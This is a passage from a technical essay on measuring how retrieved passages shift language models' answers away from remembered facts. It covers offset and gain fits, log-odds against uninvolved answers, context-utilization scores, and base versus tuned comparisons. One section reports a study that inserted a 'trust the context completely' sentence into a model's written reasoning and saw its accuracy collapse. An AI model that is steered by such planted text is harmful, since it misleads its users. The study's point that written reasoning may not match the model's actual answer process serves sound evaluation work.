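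Wang and colleagues also tested whether the line needs both an offset and a gain. On held-out questions with the neutral wording, an offset alone explained 76% of the variance in the new margins, a gain alone explained 64%, and both together explained 92%. Reversing the fitted offset cut the rate of changed answers from 14.5% to 5.4%, and reversing the gain as well lowered it only slightly further, to 5.0%.

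When LLaVA had to answer "true" or "false" instead of "yes" or "no", the offset changed from negative to positive, but the gain stayed below 1. An experimenter should therefore test more than one wording before interpreting an offset as a preference for some fact.

The gain also depends on how the margin is defined. Sentences that contradicted the correct answer gave a gain of 0.37, against 0.55 for irrelevant ones, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a greater loss of the original judgement. But a fixed push against each correct answer would also lower the gain. For example, if margins of +2 for "yes" questions and −2 for "no" questions each move 1 towards zero, the fit gives a gain of a = 0.5 and an offset of b = 0, although every margin moved by the same amount. Defining the margin for every question as the prior answer's score minus the context answer's score avoids this, because the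 push then appears as an offset.

The effect was milder in a test that more closely resembled retrieval. With irrelevant retrieved text, four models had gains of 0.75 to 0.94 and lost less than 2 points of accuracy.

### Odds against uninvolved answers

In the three-city example, the third city's probability separated copying from weaker recall. With real questions, the procedure is:

1. For each question, choose several uninvolved answers of the right type that appear in none of the passages, such as Eric Clapton and Jeff Beck for the burning guitar.
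2. Measure the closed-book log-odds of the prior answer against each of them, and of the uninvolved answers against one another.
3. Measure the same log-odds with the contradicting passage, keeping the instruction fixed.
4. Repeat with several random passages of the same length to see how far these log-odds move when the text has nothing to do with the question.

If Hendrix keeps his lead over Clapton and Beck while Townshend gains on all three, copying explains the shift without any loss of recall. Bayes' rule also explains it if a mistaken source is equally likely to name any wrong guitarist. If Hendrix falls against Clapton and Beck while the odds between those two hold steady, weaker recall becomes a more likely explanation. If the gaps between all the answers shrink in proportion, the distribution has flattened.

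The procedure can also help when a model answers "unknown". Raising the logit of "unknown" lowers the probability of every name by the same proportion, so an intact lead for Hendrix over Clapton suggests that the model still favours the fact it did not state.

This test fails in several cases. A festival account may make other performers more likely by association, which can look like weaker recall of Hendrix. A passage that lowers the probability of every remembered name equally leaves the odds between them unchanged, so the loss doesn't show. A passage that denies the prior answer can lower that answer's probability even if the model still recalls it.

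The odds may also move for no identifiable reason. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains that in a fixed prompt the odds between two options depend only on those options, but any added text makes a new prompt. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested how much the odds move when options are added to the prompt. They used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Adding one option from an unrelated subject typically moved the log-odds between the correct answer and its main rival by 0.20 to 0.23, even though the added option received at most 0.1% of the probability. Padding the list to 255 options moved them by about 1. In Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, a single added option moved them by 0.70 to 1.10.

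*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open model, and the odds moved there too. Both studies added options rather than passages, so their figures are only a rough guide. Judging by these figures, a fall of 0.5 relative to uninvolved answers probably means little, but the fall of 3 in the three-city example would be hard to dismiss. The random passages in step 4 provide the proper baseline for a given model.

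### Normalized Context Utilization

Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, proposes a score for how much a passage helps. Let U be the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer:

NCU = (U without passage − U with passage) / U without passage

If the passage raises the average token probability from 0.2 to 0.8, U falls from 1.61 to 0.22 and the score is 0.86. Negative scores are set to 0, so a passage that overturns a correct prior answer gets the same score as one that has no effect. The score can therefore measure the use of a helpful passage but not suppression.

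Without that floor, the score becomes unstable for well-known facts. If the average token probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.5, the unclipped score is about −6,300, even with the small constant that Or adds to the denominator. GPT-4o-mini's average was −7,779, which Or acknowledges comes mostly from dividing by numbers near zero. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses a similar ratio and checks that its denominator is valid.

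The "prior dominance" finding comes from a separate count, in which Or replaced the correct answer in each passage with an invented one and counted how often the correct answer's probability stayed above 0.05. The table gives this count and the same measure for other prompts, as percentages.

| Model | No passage | Correct passage | Correct passage in irrelevant text | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
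| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.6 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.9 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.9 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 47.1 |

One paper concludes that GPT-4o-mini overrode the false passage in 47.1% of cases. That overstates the evidence, because a correct answer counts as an override if its probability passes 0.05, even when the false answer has a probability of 0.90. Averaging over tokens makes the threshold easier to pass. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 has a total probability of about 0.01, but the geometric mean per token is 0.10, so it counts. GPT-4o-mini also answered more questions correctly to begin with, which explains part of its higher count.

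The count shows that false passages often left the correct answer some probability, which a record of top answers would miss. It doesn't establish that size or training caused the differences between models. Safety training may make models resist new information, as Or suggests, but Or describes the evidence as correlational and lists attention dilution among the other possible causes. The size of a shift also doesn't indicate which source is mistaken. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that when the context was wrong, answers with and without it diverged equally whether or not the model itself was right.

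### Asking the model for both answers

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) used Context-Driven Decomposition, which doesn't require answer probabilities. They told models to write out the answer according to the passage, the answer from their own knowledge, whether the two differ, which claim causes the conflict, and a final answer.

On 2,250 altered passages, these steps raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. A simple instruction to override the passage when it conflicts with established facts raised it to 73.5%, so this warning accounts for much of the gain. Without a passage, the model's accuracy was only 44.7%, so many of the correct answers were not prior answers that the model had recovered. Chen and colleagues suggest that the altered passages often still contained other evidence for the right answer. On unaltered passages,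 the five steps lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%.

To test whether the written steps influence the final answer, the researchers inserted a sentence into them stating that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative drop of 64.1%. The relative change in three Claude models ranged from a 7% drop to a 3% gain, although the five steps had improved their accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points. So better answers don't prove that a model resolved the conflict the way it wrote down. Gemini's accuracy may have dropped because its answers depend on the written steps, or because the inserted sentence was partly an instruction to follow the passage.

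The model writes its second-step answer with the passage in view, so that answer is not a closed-book prior. An experimenter can compare it with the model's answer to the same question asked separately without a passage. If the second step gives the closed-book answer where an ordinary retrieval prompt gives the context answer, the passage had not made recall impossible. If the second step doesn't give the closed-book answer, weaker recall, copying and deference all remain possible.

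### Base and tuned versions

Or names a comparison of base and tuned versions as the test needed to isolate the effect of training. Tuning can change the closed-book prior as well, and *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that base models can beat their tuned versions at recalling facts. The right quantity is therefore a difference between two shifts:

effect of tuning = (tuned with passage − tuned closed-book) − (base with passage − base closed-book)

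Suppose adding the passage lowers the log-odds of Hendrix from 2.0 to 1.5 in the base model and from 1.0 to −2.0 in the tuned one. The shifts are −0.5 and −3.0, so tuning changed the passage's effect by −2.5. Comparing only the results with the passage would give −3.5, because it would include the −1.0 difference between the models that existed without the passage.

The prompt format can distort this comparison. Pandere and colleagues gave both versions identical tokens without the chat format, which suits the base model but is unusual for the tuned one. Satvaty and colleagues found that adding the chat format lowered their measure of memorisation much more than adding a document did. Testing the tuned model in both formats would show how much of any difference between the versions comes from the format.

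A large effect of tuning shows that the architecture alone doesn't force a model to lose its prior answer, and the abstention rates of base and tuned Gemma3-27B suggest such an effect. This doesn't identify the internal mechanism, because training could have strengthened copying, weakened recall or raised the logit of "unknown". Pandere and colleagues needed internal tests to learn that tuning had mostly adjusted existing attention heads.

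Commercial providers rarely release base versions of their models. Comparing two commercial releases is a poor substitute, because size, training data and tuning may all have changed between them.

### Practical limits

Many commercial models don't return the probabilities these tests need. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned them only with reasoning switched off, and not when the answer had to follow a set format. A similar request to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed in *Get logprobs at output token level*. Providers change these rules, so an experimenter should check the exact model and settings first.

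When a model's answer probabilities are hidden, researchers can estimate them by sampling repeatedly. If an answer has probability p, the standard error of its log-odds estimated from n samples is about 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)). With 100 samples in each condition, a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.3 is a log-odds shift of −3.04, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.8. Rare answers need far more samples, and an uninvolved answer with a probability of 0.006 needs about 1,700 to appear ten times.

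It may never appear if the provider discards unlikely tokens. The user who quoted OpenAI's error message also says its interface used to accept only a "top-p" of 0.98 for some models. This setting drops the least likely tokens, which together account for up to 2% of the probability.

A model can phrase an answer of several tokens in more than one way, so the experimenter can add up the probabilities of all accepted forms, counting each form once. Keeping only single-token answers is simpler but changes the sample. When Pandere and colleagues did this, 764 of 2,146 questions were left for Llama and Qwen, and 70% of those were about athletes and their sports. The restriction removed every question whose answer was a person's name.

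Reasoning before the answer makes the final token's probability misleading. If r is the written reasoning, the probability of answer a is an average over everything the model might have written:

p(a | c, q) = Σ_r p(r | c, q) × p(a | r, c, q)

A model might choose Hendrix in 30 of 100 attempts and give its final answer a probability near 1 each time. The probability of Hendrix measured in any single attempt would then be near 0 or 1, although the overall probability is about 0.30. To estimate the overall probability, the experimenter has to sample complete responses and count the final answers.

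Identical requests can also return different probabilities, and this noise makes shifts look larger than they are. To correct for it, Rajput and colleagues ran each prompt twice, squared the shift, and subtracted half the sum of the squared differences between repeats. If the log-odds shift by 0.5 and the two runs of each prompt differ by 0.3, the corrected square is 0.25 − (0.09 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.16, or a shift of 0.4. The corrected square can be negative for a single question, so the correction is reliable only as an average over many questions.
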